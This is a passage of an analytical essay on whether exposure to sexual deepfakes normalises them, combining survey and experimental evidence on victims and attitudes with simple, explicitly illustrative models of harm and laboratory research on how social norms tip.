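### Whether familiarity weakens condemnation

Exposure also affects what people think of those who make fakes. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants, in which people judged a transgression less severely when they had already read the same description of it several times. The effect is small. In one such experiment, with 1,003 people, new wrongdoings scored an average of 70.5 for how unethical they were, and repeated ones 68.7.

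Repeated exposure can also make wrongdoing seem less unethical outside the laboratory. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, texted 607 Americans headlines about corporate wrongdoing as they went about their lives, including one about a cosmetics company that harmed animals. After 15 days, participants rated the wrongdoings they had read about repeatedly as less unethical than new ones. According to Vanderbilt University (2023), this seems to be partly because repeated headlines made people less angry, and the less angry they were, the less unethical they judged the act to be.

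In the same paper, repetition also made the reports seem truer. If the same happened with sexual deepfakes, exposure would weaken both norms, because viewers would believe the pictures a little more and object a little less to people making them.

The effect may not carry over. The participants read about wrongdoing rather than seeing it, and Association for Psychological Science's *Repeated Exposure to News Headlines Makes Behavior Seem Less Unethical* notes that Pillai still hoped to study videos and images. They also read about the same incident repeatedly. A pupil might well get bored of hearing about one girl's picture ten times, but might get angrier after hearing about ten different girls. And a drop of two points would not by itself turn condemnation into acceptance. *AI, Deepfakes, and the Normalization of Digital Harm*, a conference paper, proposes that repeated exposure to deepfakes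 desensitises young adults and so normalises unethical behaviour, but it presents this as an untested framework.

### Who accepts sexual deepfakes

Surveys are the other source of evidence on the maker norm. *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, which the consultancy Crest Advisory carried out for the police's chief scientific adviser. About 25% agreed or felt neutral when asked whether it was morally and legally acceptable to view, share, create or sell a sexual deepfake of someone who had not consented. Because that figure includes neutral answers, it doesn't mean that a quarter of the public approves. Although 92% agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, most thought other crimes, such as phone theft, did more harm.

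Men under 45 were more likely to find sexual deepfakes acceptable, as were people who watched pornography, held views close to misogyny or felt positively about AI. When asked what kinds of deepfake they had seen, 21% reported a sexual one of a stranger and 14% reported one of someone they knew. People under 45 were also more likely to have come across deepfakes in general.

A single survey can't show whether this is normalisation, with young men minding fakes less because they see more of them. Men who already see nothing wrong with sexual deepfakes are also more likely to look for them, and hostility towards women could lead to both the viewing and the attitude. If exposure alone were responsible, women under 45 should have become more accepting too, but the survey's finding is specific to men.

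Surveys in other countries also find that people strongly condemn sexual deepfakes, though less so in some circumstances. In *'It's still abuse'* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026), 7,231 people in Australia, Britain and the United States judged short hypothetical cases. Their condemnation was weaker when the target was a celebrity rather than a partner, or when the maker kept the picture for personal use. *Violation of my body* (Brigham, Wei and colleagues, 2024) asked 315 Americans to imagine that someone had made a fake video of them. They strongly opposed making a sexual one and opposed sharing it even more, but some found it more acceptable for others to seek it out.

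People's behaviour reflects that tolerance of viewers. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, reports a survey by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues. It is probably the same survey as Henry, Beard and Given's, since it covered the same three countries and also had 7,231 respondents. In it, 3.2% of respondents admitted to having made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake, with 6.1% in Britain, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States (the total is apparently so low because the countries are weighted by population). Many more people, 18%, had deliberately looked at such images, including 29% of men and 8% of women. Their most common reason was curiosity.

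The makers' reasons suggest that some expect approval. The most common were experimenting with the technology and showing off, and people who shared the images most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. Someone who shows off a fake expects at least part of the audience to be impressed. This is possible even in a country where most adults condemn the practice, because the expectations that matter are those within the maker's own reference network. Surveys that ask people what they personally find acceptable don't measure these expectations. It would be better to ask a 15-year-old boy what his friends would think of him if he made a fake.

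The public seems to condemn sexual deepfakes even when they are obviously fake, though makers might hope that a joke that deceives nobody would count as harmless. Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, found in a representative sample of American adults that labelling a pornographic deepfake as fictional did not make it seem any less wrong, while labelling other kinds of deepfake made them seem substantially less wrong. People therefore condemn sexual deepfakes for something other than deception, and their condemnation could survive even if nobody believed the pictures any more, which would help sustain the norm against making them. The finding also counts against the idea that common knowledge that such pictures are fake would make them harmless.

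Measuring normalisation would require asking comparable people the same questions every year or two, and there seems to be no such series for sexual deepfakes. The surveys from 2021, 2024 and 2026 all found strong condemnation, so disapproval has evidently not collapsed as the tools have spread. But the surveys asked different questions, and Henry, Beard and Given's respondents were not very familiar with the technology, so their answers can't show what exposure does.

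### What victims report

The best recent figures on adult victims come from a team led by Nicola Henry of RMIT University in Melbourne. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that 7% of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States had experienced such abuse since turning 18, meaning that someone had made, shared or threatened to release an AI-generated intimate image of them without consent. Almost 87% of these victims reported at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances. Together, the two percentages imply that about 6% of adults have experienced such abuse and been affected in at least one of these ways.

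The 87% covers harms ranging from a bad week to a lost job, and it leaves out people who never found out a picture of them existed. Some of those people will have noticed no harm, but others may have lost friends or work without learning why.

Men reported the abuse more often than women (10.2% against 3.8%). This is surprising because Desroches and colleagues cite earlier research in which most deepfake videos online were sexual and disproportionately showed women. The findings could both be correct, because a count of videos on public websites gives great weight to a few famous women who appear in many of them, while a survey counts each victim once and includes private images and threats. People in Umbach's survey who admitted sharing sexual deepfakes also reported sharing images of men more often than images of women (56% against 41%).

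Women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety and damage to their mental and physical health. *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* (2026) attributes this to a sexual double standard, in which people shame women for sexual behaviour they tolerate in men, and a fabricated picture sets off the same shaming. Women and men may also suffer different kinds of abuse, which could explain part of the difference. But the people around women know as much about AI as the people around men. If similar pictures still harm women more, then some of the harm depends on how people judge women, and learning that pictures are easy to fake will not necessarily change that.

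Other harms could get worse as people learn about the technology. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) describe victims who have lost trust in other people and are constantly on guard because somebody might make or distribute another video. Knowing that anyone could make a deepfake lets viewers dismiss one, but it also gives victims reason to fear the next. About six in ten people in the Crest survey were very or somewhat worried that someone would make a deepfake of them, and women were more likely to worry.

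Researchers do not yet know whether victims suffer less when everyone around them knows that the picture is fake. Dan's experiment suggests that a credible correction could prevent much of the damage a believable fake does to a victim's reputation. The experiment did not measure fear or humiliation, because the politician in the video was not a participant.

### Children

For *AI and non-AI facilitated online child sexual victimisation*, Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 at the start of 2026. ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking* describes the study as the first to measure AI's part in this kind of abuse across a population.

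Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that AI was involved in more than one in four cases in which somebody shared sexual images without consent. At least one in 25 respondents had experienced AI-related sexual victimisation online before turning 18 or had a close friend who had. Because this includes friends, the share who were victims themselves must be lower. Girls were victims of online sexual abuse more often overall, but boys were significantly more likely to be the targets when AI was involved. More than a third of the teenagers worried that someone might use AI to make fake images of them or of people they cared about.

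Among victims of any kind of online sexual abuse, 13.2% reported it to a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline, while 18.7% told an AI chatbot. A chatbot may give good advice, but it can't intervene with a victim's classmates. Schools and police hear about only a small part of the problem, so a fall in reports to them would be poor evidence that norms had improved.

### Sexual deepfakes and deception compared

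For sexual deepfakes, the condition that viewers who disbelieve a picture will treat the person in it as before seems weakest. Viewers who knew a video was fake still thought worse of a fictional official, and of Pelosi and Buma, and there is no obvious reason why sexual images should be easier to disregard. But nobody in these experiments knew the person in the video personally, and the results could differ for a classmate or colleague. The condition about common knowledge remains untested, because the researchers asked viewers for their own opinions, not what they expected others to think.

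The norm against making these pictures has held up better, at least in adults' personal opinions. It is unknown whether the norm holds in the groups of friends where teenagers make and share them, and the moral repetition effect gives only a weak reason to expect that familiarity will erode it.

Exposure gives people some of the protection against deception that its defenders hope for. People who have just heard that deepfakes exist rely less on a fake confession, but they also rely less on a real one, and voters and employees need to tell the two apart. Wrongly dismissing a real bribery confession helps a corrupt official, whereas the same mistake about a sexual image usually helps the person shown.

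Fact-checks and specific labels, if accurate, are more promising here because they concern one particular video. Someone has to do the checking, so exposure alone will not produce them. Voice fraud is harder to judge. Hughes and colleagues found that a cloned voice could shape what people thought of Chris, but those listeners were forming an opinion of a stranger, whereas an employee has to decide whether to send money. An experiment could test whether employees who have heard many cloned voices ring back more often, or just trust their managers less.

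## How the harm of a transition adds up

Even if exposure eventually produces the audience norm, people get hurt in the meantime, and the case for waiting depends partly on how many. A small model helps show what that number depends on. It is an original illustration with invented inputs, so its totals are useful only for comparing courses of action.

Let A be the share of people who hold the audience norm, and R the number of people targeted with a sexual deepfake each year. Assume a targeted person comes to harm unless the people around them hold the norm. The harm rate is then R(1 − A) people a year. If R is 100,000 and 30% of people hold the norm, 70,000 people come to harm that year. Transition harm is the sum of this rate over time. The maker norm affects the harm rate through R, because discouraging makers reduces the number of targets.

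### A norm that spreads on a fixed schedule

The simplest assumption is that the audience norm spreads at its own pace, however many deepfakes there are. Suppose that it follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again:

A = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − T)))

Here t is the number of years since the capability arrived, T is the midpoint, when half of all people hold the norm, and k is the steepness of the curve. Adding up the harm rate over all years gives:

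total harm = (R/k) ln(1 + e^(kT))

With R = 100,000, a midpoint of T = 10 years and k = 0.5, about 1.0 million people are harmed in total. That is almost exactly R × T, the total if nobody held the norm for ten years and then everybody adopted it at once. Moving the midpoint to year 7 lowers the total to about 0.71 million, so reaching the midpoint a year earlier spares roughly 100,000 people.

Doubling the steepness k halves the time the norm takes to climb from 10% to 90%, from about nine years to four and a half, but changes the total harm by only about 0.1%. A steeper curve protects more people after the midpoint and fewer before it, and the two effects nearly cancel out. The total therefore depends much more on the date of the midpoint than on the speed of the change. A campaign that spends ten years preparing a sudden change does no better than a gradual change with the same midpoint.

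Some evidence from language suggests that institutions can bring the midpoint forward. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (Amato, Lacasa and colleagues, 2018) tracked 2,541 norms of spelling and word use in English and Spanish books from 1800 to 2008. When the Royal Spanish Academy changed an official spelling, writers switched abruptly. In the model the researchers fitted to the data, a writer with no fixed habit had a 20% chance of following the Academy instead of copying current usage. The chance was 2% for American dictionaries, which had influence but no official authority. Where no institution took sides, the change could take decades, and one Spanish verb form took about two centuries to go from roughly 20% of uses to 80%.

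This suggests that an authority can speed up the adoption of a norm, but in the year of a Spanish spelling reform, the new spelling already accounted for 42% of uses on average, so the Academy was mostly accelerating changes that had begun without it. People also have little temptation to break a spelling convention, so a school or a government might have less influence over how teenagers treat a classmate.

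Waiting has a further problem if the norm does not start to spread immediately. Feltgen, Fagard and Nadal (2017), in *Frequency patterns of semantic change*, found that when a word takes on a new meaning, its frequency stays nearly flat for a while before the S-curve begins. If the audience norm behaved like this, nearly R people would be harmed in each flat year, and nobody could tell how many such years remained. Baronchelli (2024), in *Shaping new norms for AI*, expects that norms about AI that form without any authority may emerge suddenly, with little warning, and may not be the best available.

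### Learning only from harm

On a fixed schedule, the norm would spread just as fast if there were hardly any deepfakes. The exposure argument assumes something closer to the opposite, that people learn because they meet the capability and its effects. In the extreme case, they learn only when somebody comes to harm, and they learn how to respond from people who already hold the norm:

dA/dt = λR(1 − A)A

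The left side is the speed at which the norm spreads, and λ (lambda) is the amount people learn from each victim. The number of victims grows at the rate R(1 − A), which also appears on the right side. Dividing one rate by the other cancels both R and time, so each additional victim raises A by the same percentage of its current value. If A₀ is the share who hold the norm at the start, then:

total harm = ln(1/A₀)/λ

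If A₀ = 0.05 and λ = 0.3 per 100,000 victims, the share starts at 5% and grows by a factor of about 1.35 with every 100,000 victims. It reaches 100% after ten such increases, so the total is about 1.0 million victims.

R does not appear in the formula. If a restriction on nudify apps halves R, the norm takes about 39 years instead of 20 to go from 5% to 95%, but a million people are still harmed. Delaying the apps by two years delays all of the harm by two years. If people learned this way, Altman's argument for giving society early exposure to a capability would be hard to fault, at least on the number of victims. Holding the capability back would protect today's teenagers, but later teenagers would be harmed in their place.

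Intervention could still help by changing how much people learn from each case. Doubling λ halves the total to about 500,000, and doubling A₀ to 10% cuts it to about 770,000. In Thibodaux, adults doubted that the pictures existed and the app deleted the evidence, so the case probably taught the victim's classmates very little about how to treat her. A school that believed the victim and promptly told pupils what happened could teach them more, though the publicity might hurt her.

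People behave similarly in epidemics, protecting themselves more as a disease becomes more common. *A data-driven model for influenza transmission incorporating media effects* calls this prevalence elastic behaviour and reports it for measles and HIV. People also respond to news and official advice. *The impact of awareness on epidemic spreading in networks* distinguishes between what people learn from cases around them and what they learn from the media, which can warn them before anyone nearby falls ill.

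### Learning without victims

School lessons, news reports and public demonstrations could similarly spread the audience norm before a particular school has a victim. Let μ (mu) be the rate at which the norm spreads through such channels:

dA/dt = (λR(1 − A) + μ)A

With μ = 0.1 a year and the other inputs unchanged, the total falls from about 1.0 million to about 640,000. Halving R as well reduces it to about 480,000.

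Halving R now helps because the transition has a fixed distance to cover, and slowing it lets teaching cover more of that distance. The distance is ln(1/A₀), or about 3.0 units. Every 100,000 victims cover 0.3 units and every year of teaching covers 0.1, so each year of teaching replaces what people would otherwise have learned from about 33,000 victims. At the original R, the norm reaches everyone after about 11 years, with teaching covering 1.1 units and victims 1.9. At half that R, the transition lasts nearly 16 years, so teaching covers 1.55 units, victims cover only 1.45, and fewer people are harmed.

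Slowing a capability therefore saves people only if they are learning from something else in the meantime. Without other teaching, a slower release postpones the harm but doesn't reduce it. The approximate totals compare as follows:

| Intervention | Fixed schedule | Learning only from harm | Learning from harm and teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 640,000 |
| Halve R | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 480,000 |
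| Delay the capability by two years | 800,000 | 1,000,000 | 590,000 |

The delay saves about 50,000 people in the last column only if teaching works before the capability arrives. Altman's experience with ChatGPT is a reason to doubt this, because most people ignored it until they could use it. If pupils ignore a lesson about nudify apps until one reaches their school, μ is zero during the delay and the saving disappears.

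Economists who study how fast to adopt AI also disagree about how society learns about its risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that adoption should be gradual when society can learn about a technology's risks over time. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that in their model society learns about the risks even if no one uses the technology. If regulators learn about harm only from real use, faster adoption can be better. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 each year but has a 60% chance of also doing damage of 2. Using it for a year loses 0.2 on average. But the regulator then knows whether it is harmful and can withdraw it if so. The following year is therefore worth 0.4 on average, which more than makes up for the first year's loss.

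This reasoning applies poorly to sexual deepfakes, because there is little doubt that they do harm and nobody can recall an app once people have downloaded it. Gans also finds that when adoption is irreversible, a regulator who expects the technology to do more good than harm should start more cautiously.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning and conclude that a limit on how fast a technology can scale up gives the best protection against the worst case. Slow scaling can also give people time to reduce the harm, and they show how to model this by letting a dangerous technology become safe at some rate. This rate plays the same role as μ. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the corresponding rate as the main unknown in a model of a much larger danger, the loss of human control over AI. In that model, extra time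 is valuable only if safety research uses it to improve protection, and nobody has measured how productive that research is.

Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release their most advanced systems in stages to give society more time to adapt. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the period before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and argues for using it to build defences. Toner is writing about cyberattacks and biological weapons, where defences include better security at power stations and stockpiles of protective equipment. The equivalent for sexual deepfakes would be to teach pupils, teachers and employers, before the apps reach them, how to respond.

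OpenAI tried something similar with cloned voices. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), it announced that it would not yet widely release Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. It also urged banks to stop using voices to confirm customers' identities and called for public education about deceptive AI content. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions apparently still accepted voiceprints, according to Lichtenberg's *AI's voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified* (2025). Altman also pointed out that a company can't stop a technology from existing by not releasing it. Banks were still rethinking their identity checks in September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces*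 (2026).

Some banks may have changed their checks because of the warning, and Altman gave no figures for those that hadn't. But one company's restraint could have only a limited effect on R when others could build similar tools. A delay also does little good unless people use it to prepare, and evidently not everyone heard the warning or was persuaded by it.

### Harm that remains when nobody believes the picture

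Benn and Kirkpatrick's arguments about consent, and the distress of victims whose pictures few people believed, suggest that a sexual deepfake still harms its victim when everyone around them holds the audience norm. The calculation so far has counted that harm as zero. Suppose instead that a deepfake does 30% as much harm when nobody believes it. With R = 100,000, the harm each year would then be equivalent to 30,000 fully harmed people, even after everyone holds the norm. This harm continues indefinitely, so a comparison needs a time limit, say 30 years.

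On the fixed schedule, the total harm over 30 years is equivalent to about 1.6 million people. Moving the midpoint from year 10 to year 7 now reduces that total by about 210,000, compared with nearly 300,000 before, because disbelief prevents only part of the harm. Halving R reduces it by 800,000. Laws, restrictions and a stronger maker norm, which reduce the number of pictures, therefore become more valuable relative to measures that only change how viewers respond.

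In this case, halving R helps even if people learn only from harm. If they learn as much as before from each victim whose picture is believed, halving R for the whole 30 years cuts the total from about 1.6 million to 1.1 million. About nine-tenths of that reduction is harm prevented rather than postponed. The finding that slowing a capability only postpones harm therefore applies only to harm that depends on belief.

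Voice fraud fits the simpler model better. If an employee gets a call in the manager's cloned voice and calls the manager back to check before paying, the company loses a few minutes. Waiting is easier to defend for voice fraud than for sexual images, provided employees learn to check.

### Cheaper tools

R is also unlikely to stay constant. Toner notes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good laptop a couple of years later. Tools that run on a laptop let more people make deepfakes, though they don't necessarily lead to more victims. Suppose that R starts at 100,000 and grows by 22% a year, ignoring the harm that deepfakes do even when nobody believes them.

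On the fixed schedule, the total rises to about 4.4 million, and moving the midpoint from year 10 to year 7 halves it. Doubling the steepness, k, now makes a difference too. It reduces the total from 4.4 million to about 3.4 million, because fewer people adopt the norm late, when there are many more deepfakes. An early push and a restriction that keeps R from growing are both worth much more in this situation.

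If people learn only from harm, growth in R doesn't change the total of a million people harmed. They are harmed sooner, and the norm reaches 95% in about eight years instead of 20. Someone who believes that people learn only this way could count rapid spread as an advantage, since society gets through the transition faster. But with teaching at μ = 0.1, growth raises the total from 640,000 to about 760,000, because the transition is over in seven years and there is less time to teach.

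### What the model omits

The model counts every victim equally, so a girl who leaves school for ten weeks counts the same as an adult who is embarrassed for an afternoon. The total also doesn't show whether the victims are mostly children or mostly women. Two policies with the same total could therefore differ greatly in whom they harm and how badly. A restriction that kept nudify apps out of schools for five years might be worthwhile even if it only postponed harm, because those pupils would be adults when the apps reached them and might cope better.

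A is also a single figure for a whole society, although people take their norms from those around them. If half of all people hold the norm, that could mean half of every class, or every pupil in some schools and none in others. In every version above, A can only rise. If seeing deepfakes made people more credulous, or made creating them seem normal, A could fall, and waiting would do worse than in any of those versions.

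Restrictions also do harm, which the model leaves out. During Voice Engine's trial, doctors used a recording from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour. Slower release means fewer cases like this. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that extraordinary government restrictions impose extraordinary burdens, citing the decades of diplomacy, inspections and military confrontation behind nuclear nonproliferation. Keeping a nudify app out of an app store is a far smaller step and loses far less of value. Gan reports customers' lost services separately from risk and doesn't convert one into the other. That would be sensible here too, since any conversion between restored voices and humiliated teenagers would be arbitrary.

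Surveys could supply some of the real inputs. To estimate R, they would have to ask whether anyone had targeted the respondent in the past twelve months, because existing figures for adults cover everything since they turned 18. Repeating the question every year would show how fast R is growing. The pupil surveys and the comparison of victims that would test Wells's argument could also help estimate A and the harm that remains without belief.

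The values of λ and μ are harder to find, because a school that has just had a case usually also gets a lesson or an assembly about it. Researchers could give the lesson to randomly chosen schools and question pupils before it and a year later, separating schools that had a case in between from those that didn't. If the lesson changed pupils' answers even in schools without a case, that would be a good reason to delay the apps while other schools taught it.

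## How norms tip in models and laboratory experiments

A lesson about deepfakes can change what every pupil in a class thinks without changing how any of them behaves, because each may be waiting for the others to stop laughing at deepfakes first. Sociologists and economists have modeled when such a group stays stuck and when it changes suddenly, and have tested their models in games where it costs paid volunteers money to differ from others.

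### Thresholds and cascades

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person in a group a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does. His main example was a riot, which becomes safer to join as the crowd grows because the police can arrest only so many people. People differ in how much safety they need, and someone with a threshold of zero will break a window even if no one else has acted.

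Suppose ten boys share a group chat where somebody keeps posting fake nudes, and each boy has a threshold for objecting, which is the number of objections he needs to see before he adds his own. The thresholds run from zero to nine, with one boy at each. The boy with a threshold of zero objects first, which is enough for the boy with a threshold of one to object. Their two objections are enough for the next boy, and so on until all ten have objected.

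If the boy who needed one prior objection now needs two, the boy with a threshold of zero still objects, but no one joins him. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, yet someone reading the two chats would still conclude that the first contained ten decent boys and the second contained nine callous ones. Granovetter warns against inferring what a group's members want from what the group does.

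The example also shows why persuading people may achieve nothing. If a teacher lowers the most reluctant boy's threshold from nine to five, the stuck chat doesn't change. Lowering another boy's threshold from two to one sets off the whole cascade, even though it is arguably a smaller change of mind.

In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose thresholds are at or below x, and r(t) the share who have acted by step t. Then:

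r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops when F(r) = r. In the stuck chat this happens at r = 10%, because one boy has objected and he is the only one with a threshold of one or less.

Real people are less consistent than this. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated people who occasionally act too early or fail to act when their threshold is met, with an average error rate of about 3%. They drew groups of 100 from a population with an average threshold of 25%. Without errors, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With errors, participation eventually spread through all of them, because someone acted by mistake when it had stalled and set off the others. It spread faster in groups of 1,000, while groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as without errors.

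A friendship group or class chat is closer in size to ten people than to 1,000. If the simulation is a fair guide, one pupil's courage or absence could decide which norm such a group adopts, and two similar classes could end up with opposite norms. A country's norms would be easier to predict from how strongly its people feel on average.

### A paid naming game

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a committed minority, a group that keeps to an alternative whatever the others do, could overturn an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired partners saw a photograph of the same face, and each typed a name for it. Each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Participants saw only their partner's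 answer and did not know how many others were playing.

Every group soon agreed on a name. Then the researchers' confederates all began entering a different one, such as "Mary", and never stopped. The confederates made up less than 25% of five groups and 25% or more of the other five.

When the minority made up less than 25% of a group, on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. When it made up 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of them were. A minority of 31% won over everybody. In one pair of groups, one extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. According to the supplement to Centola and colleagues' paper, the largest minority that failed was 21%, so the experiment puts the tipping point for this game between 21% and 25%.

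Centola and colleagues explain the result with a model of memory. Each person uses whichever name they have seen most often in their last M encounters. If a quarter of the group is committed to "Mary" and M is 12, a person sees "Mary" about three times in 12 encounters on average. But by chance, about 1.4% of people will have seen it at least seven times. They switch, and their partners then see "Mary" more often, so more of them switch. With M at 12, the model tips when the committed group reaches 24.2% of a large population.

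If people remember 100 encounters, a lucky run like this almost never happens, and the minority must make up about 40% of the population. If they remember only four, a little over 10% may be enough. The participants behaved as though they remembered between 9 and 13 encounters, and on that assumption the model correctly predicted about 80% of their choices.

This suggests that a norm gets harder to overturn the longer people have lived with it. A school might then find it easier to change how pupils respond to sexual deepfakes in the first few months than after two years, when everybody remembers dozens of times the others laughed. This is only a modest reason not to wait, because remembering names in a game is very different from remembering how friends behaved.

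In the same model, a committed minority of any size eventually wins, because its members are the only agents that never change. A minority below the tipping point can take so long to win that its eventual success makes no practical difference. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes simulations in which agents could move around, and the minority always won eventually in those too. When transition harm accumulates every year, however, waiting thirty years for the norm to change does much more harm than waiting one.

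The Annenberg School for Communication publicised the 25% figure in *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, and newspaper columnists and climate activists took it up. But Centola and colleagues write that they do not expect the figure to be universal. *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, an essay that traces the figure's press coverage, argues that the experiment is extremely weak evidence about issues people care about.

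That criticism seems right. The name of a face in a photograph is a convention, and nobody thinks less of a stranger for choosing a different one. Centola and colleagues also simulated people who preferred one name over the other. A committed minority could still establish the new name when the others valued the old one twice as much, and a minority of less than 10% was enough when the others valued the new one twice as much. But the simulated people did not punish each other for deviating, and such punishment is much of what keeps a social norm in place.

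### When everyone comes to want the change

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, added a penalty for deviating. They divided 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, into 54 societies, most with 20 members. In each round the computer paired the members at random, and each chose blue or green. At first everybody earned more by choosing blue, so blue became the norm. Then, at random times, green became the better-paying choice for one member after another, until nearly everyone would have been better off if the whole society had switched. All the members knew this was happening and how fast.

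Partners who chose different colours both received a penalty. A person's penalty was larger when more of the society was choosing the other colour, so the first people to choose green lost the most.

Let b be the extra amount a person earns from their preferred colour, p the maximum penalty, and q the share of the society choosing green. Suppose that the penalty is proportional to the share choosing the other colour. Someone who chooses green meets a partner who chose blue with probability 1 − q, and then pays p(1 − q), so the expected penalty is p(1 − q)². Someone who chooses blue has an expected penalty of pq². The difference between them is p(1 − 2q). A person who prefers green gains by switching once b is at least this large, which happens when q reaches:

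tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5b/p

Some people will switch before that point because they expect their example to bring the change forward. Let γ (gamma) be the number of rounds by which someone thinks that switching now will speed up the change. Each of those rounds is worth another b to them, so the total benefit is (1 + γ)b, and that person's own threshold is:

f = 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p

A person whose f is zero or less is willing to go first. In the baseline condition, b/p was 0.14, which gives a tipping threshold of 43%. A person would need a γ of about 6.1 to go first, which means believing that one person's choice could bring the change forward by six rounds. Where b/p was 0.4, the threshold was 30% and a γ of 1.5 was enough.

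Andreoni and colleagues estimated from the results that γ averaged 1.73, with a standard deviation of 1.91. If γ is normally distributed, about one person in 100 would be willing to go first in the baseline condition, compared with more than half when the tipping threshold was 30%. A moderate difference in incentives can therefore make change nearly certain where it would otherwise almost certainly fail. The researchers expected societies to change when the threshold was below about 35% and not to change when it was much higher.

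| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalties | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Ten members instead of 20 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for instigators | 43% | 3 of 6 |
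| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The baseline condition is a good test of waiting because nobody intervened, and people came to want the change without persuasion and knew that the others were coming to want it too. None of the six societies changed, and the share choosing green never exceeded 20%. But waiting worked in 11 of the 12 societies where green brought a larger benefit or the penalty was smaller. Whether a society can rely on waiting therefore depends partly on how much the first people to break the old norm stand to lose.

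Andreoni and colleagues report that their model correctly predicted the outcome in 96% of the 24 societies in the first four rows of the table. In the other 30, the tipping threshold was 43%, and 16 societies changed anyway. The researchers explain this by a higher γ (345% higher with the poll, for example), but they worked out the increase from the results, so these societies don't test the model in the same way. The model also gives the right outcome for all of Centola's groups.

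### Penalties, polls and rewards

When the members could set the penalties themselves, they raised them, although lower penalties would have made change cheaper for everyone. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers explain that people who still preferred blue first chose high penalties for deviating. People who already preferred green then did the same, because a society split between two colours cost everyone money and high penalties discouraged anybody from starting a split. Those who had just lost a lot from a mismatch were especially likely to raise the penalty. So the old norm survived even when nearly everybody would have preferred the new one.

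Something similar could happen in the group chat. A boy who privately dislikes the fakes might still mock whoever objects, because the last objection led to a week of arguments and he doesn't want another. The rest of the chat would see this as approval of the pictures.

The poll was the most successful of the measures that left incentives unchanged. In round 14, when a clear majority was likely to prefer green, members stated their preferred colour. In the public information condition, the instructions described what people in other societies had preferred at each stage. Together the two measures changed nine of 12 societies (the VoxEU summary gives ten). Members already knew how preferences were shifting, so they can have learned little from either measure. The measures probably worked by making the preference for green common knowledge, so that each person could expect the others to act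 on it. Public pledges rely on the same kind of expectation.

Faster feedback, which immediately showed people what the others were choosing, did little good. Members made fewer attempts to start a change than in the baseline condition, apparently because they could see at once that almost everyone was still choosing blue. This is a problem for the exposure argument, because ordinary exposure resembles the faster feedback more than it resembles the poll. A pupil who sees a deepfake in a group chat also sees who laughs and who stays silent, but not who dislikes it.

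A school could run a similar poll by asking pupils anonymously whether they would think less of a classmate who shared a fake nude, then announcing the result to the whole year. If most said yes, it would become common knowledge that most pupils disapprove. But the researchers held their poll when they expected a majority to want the change, and a school wouldn't know in advance what most of its pupils thought. Adults' condemnation of sexual deepfakes is weak evidence of what a particular group of 14-year-olds thinks. If most of the boys said they would be impressed, announcing the result could strengthen the wrong norm. Even if a poll changed the norm in one group, the change might not spread to others.

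Rewarding the people who go first was less effective. A bonus went to the four members who had chosen the winning colour for longest. A group of instigators formed in all six societies, but only three societies changed. Andreoni and colleagues point out that the bonus motivates the boldest people but not the slightly more cautious ones who have to follow them, which is the same gap as in the stuck group chat. Similarly, a school that gives a prize to one outspoken pupil may not get others to speak up.

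Some people went first even without a bonus. Even in societies that changed, the large majority of these instigators would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue in every round. They tended to tolerate risk and dislike conforming, and men and women were about equally likely to go first. Participants earned about $36 on average, so the losses were small, but a girl who publicly stands by a friend after a fake circulates could lose most of her other friends. An intervention that depends on volunteers like her shifts some of the transition harm onto them.

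It would be safer to reduce the penalty for everybody, as in the condition with a 23% threshold. A school could do this by dealing quickly with anyone who retaliates against a pupil for objecting or reporting.

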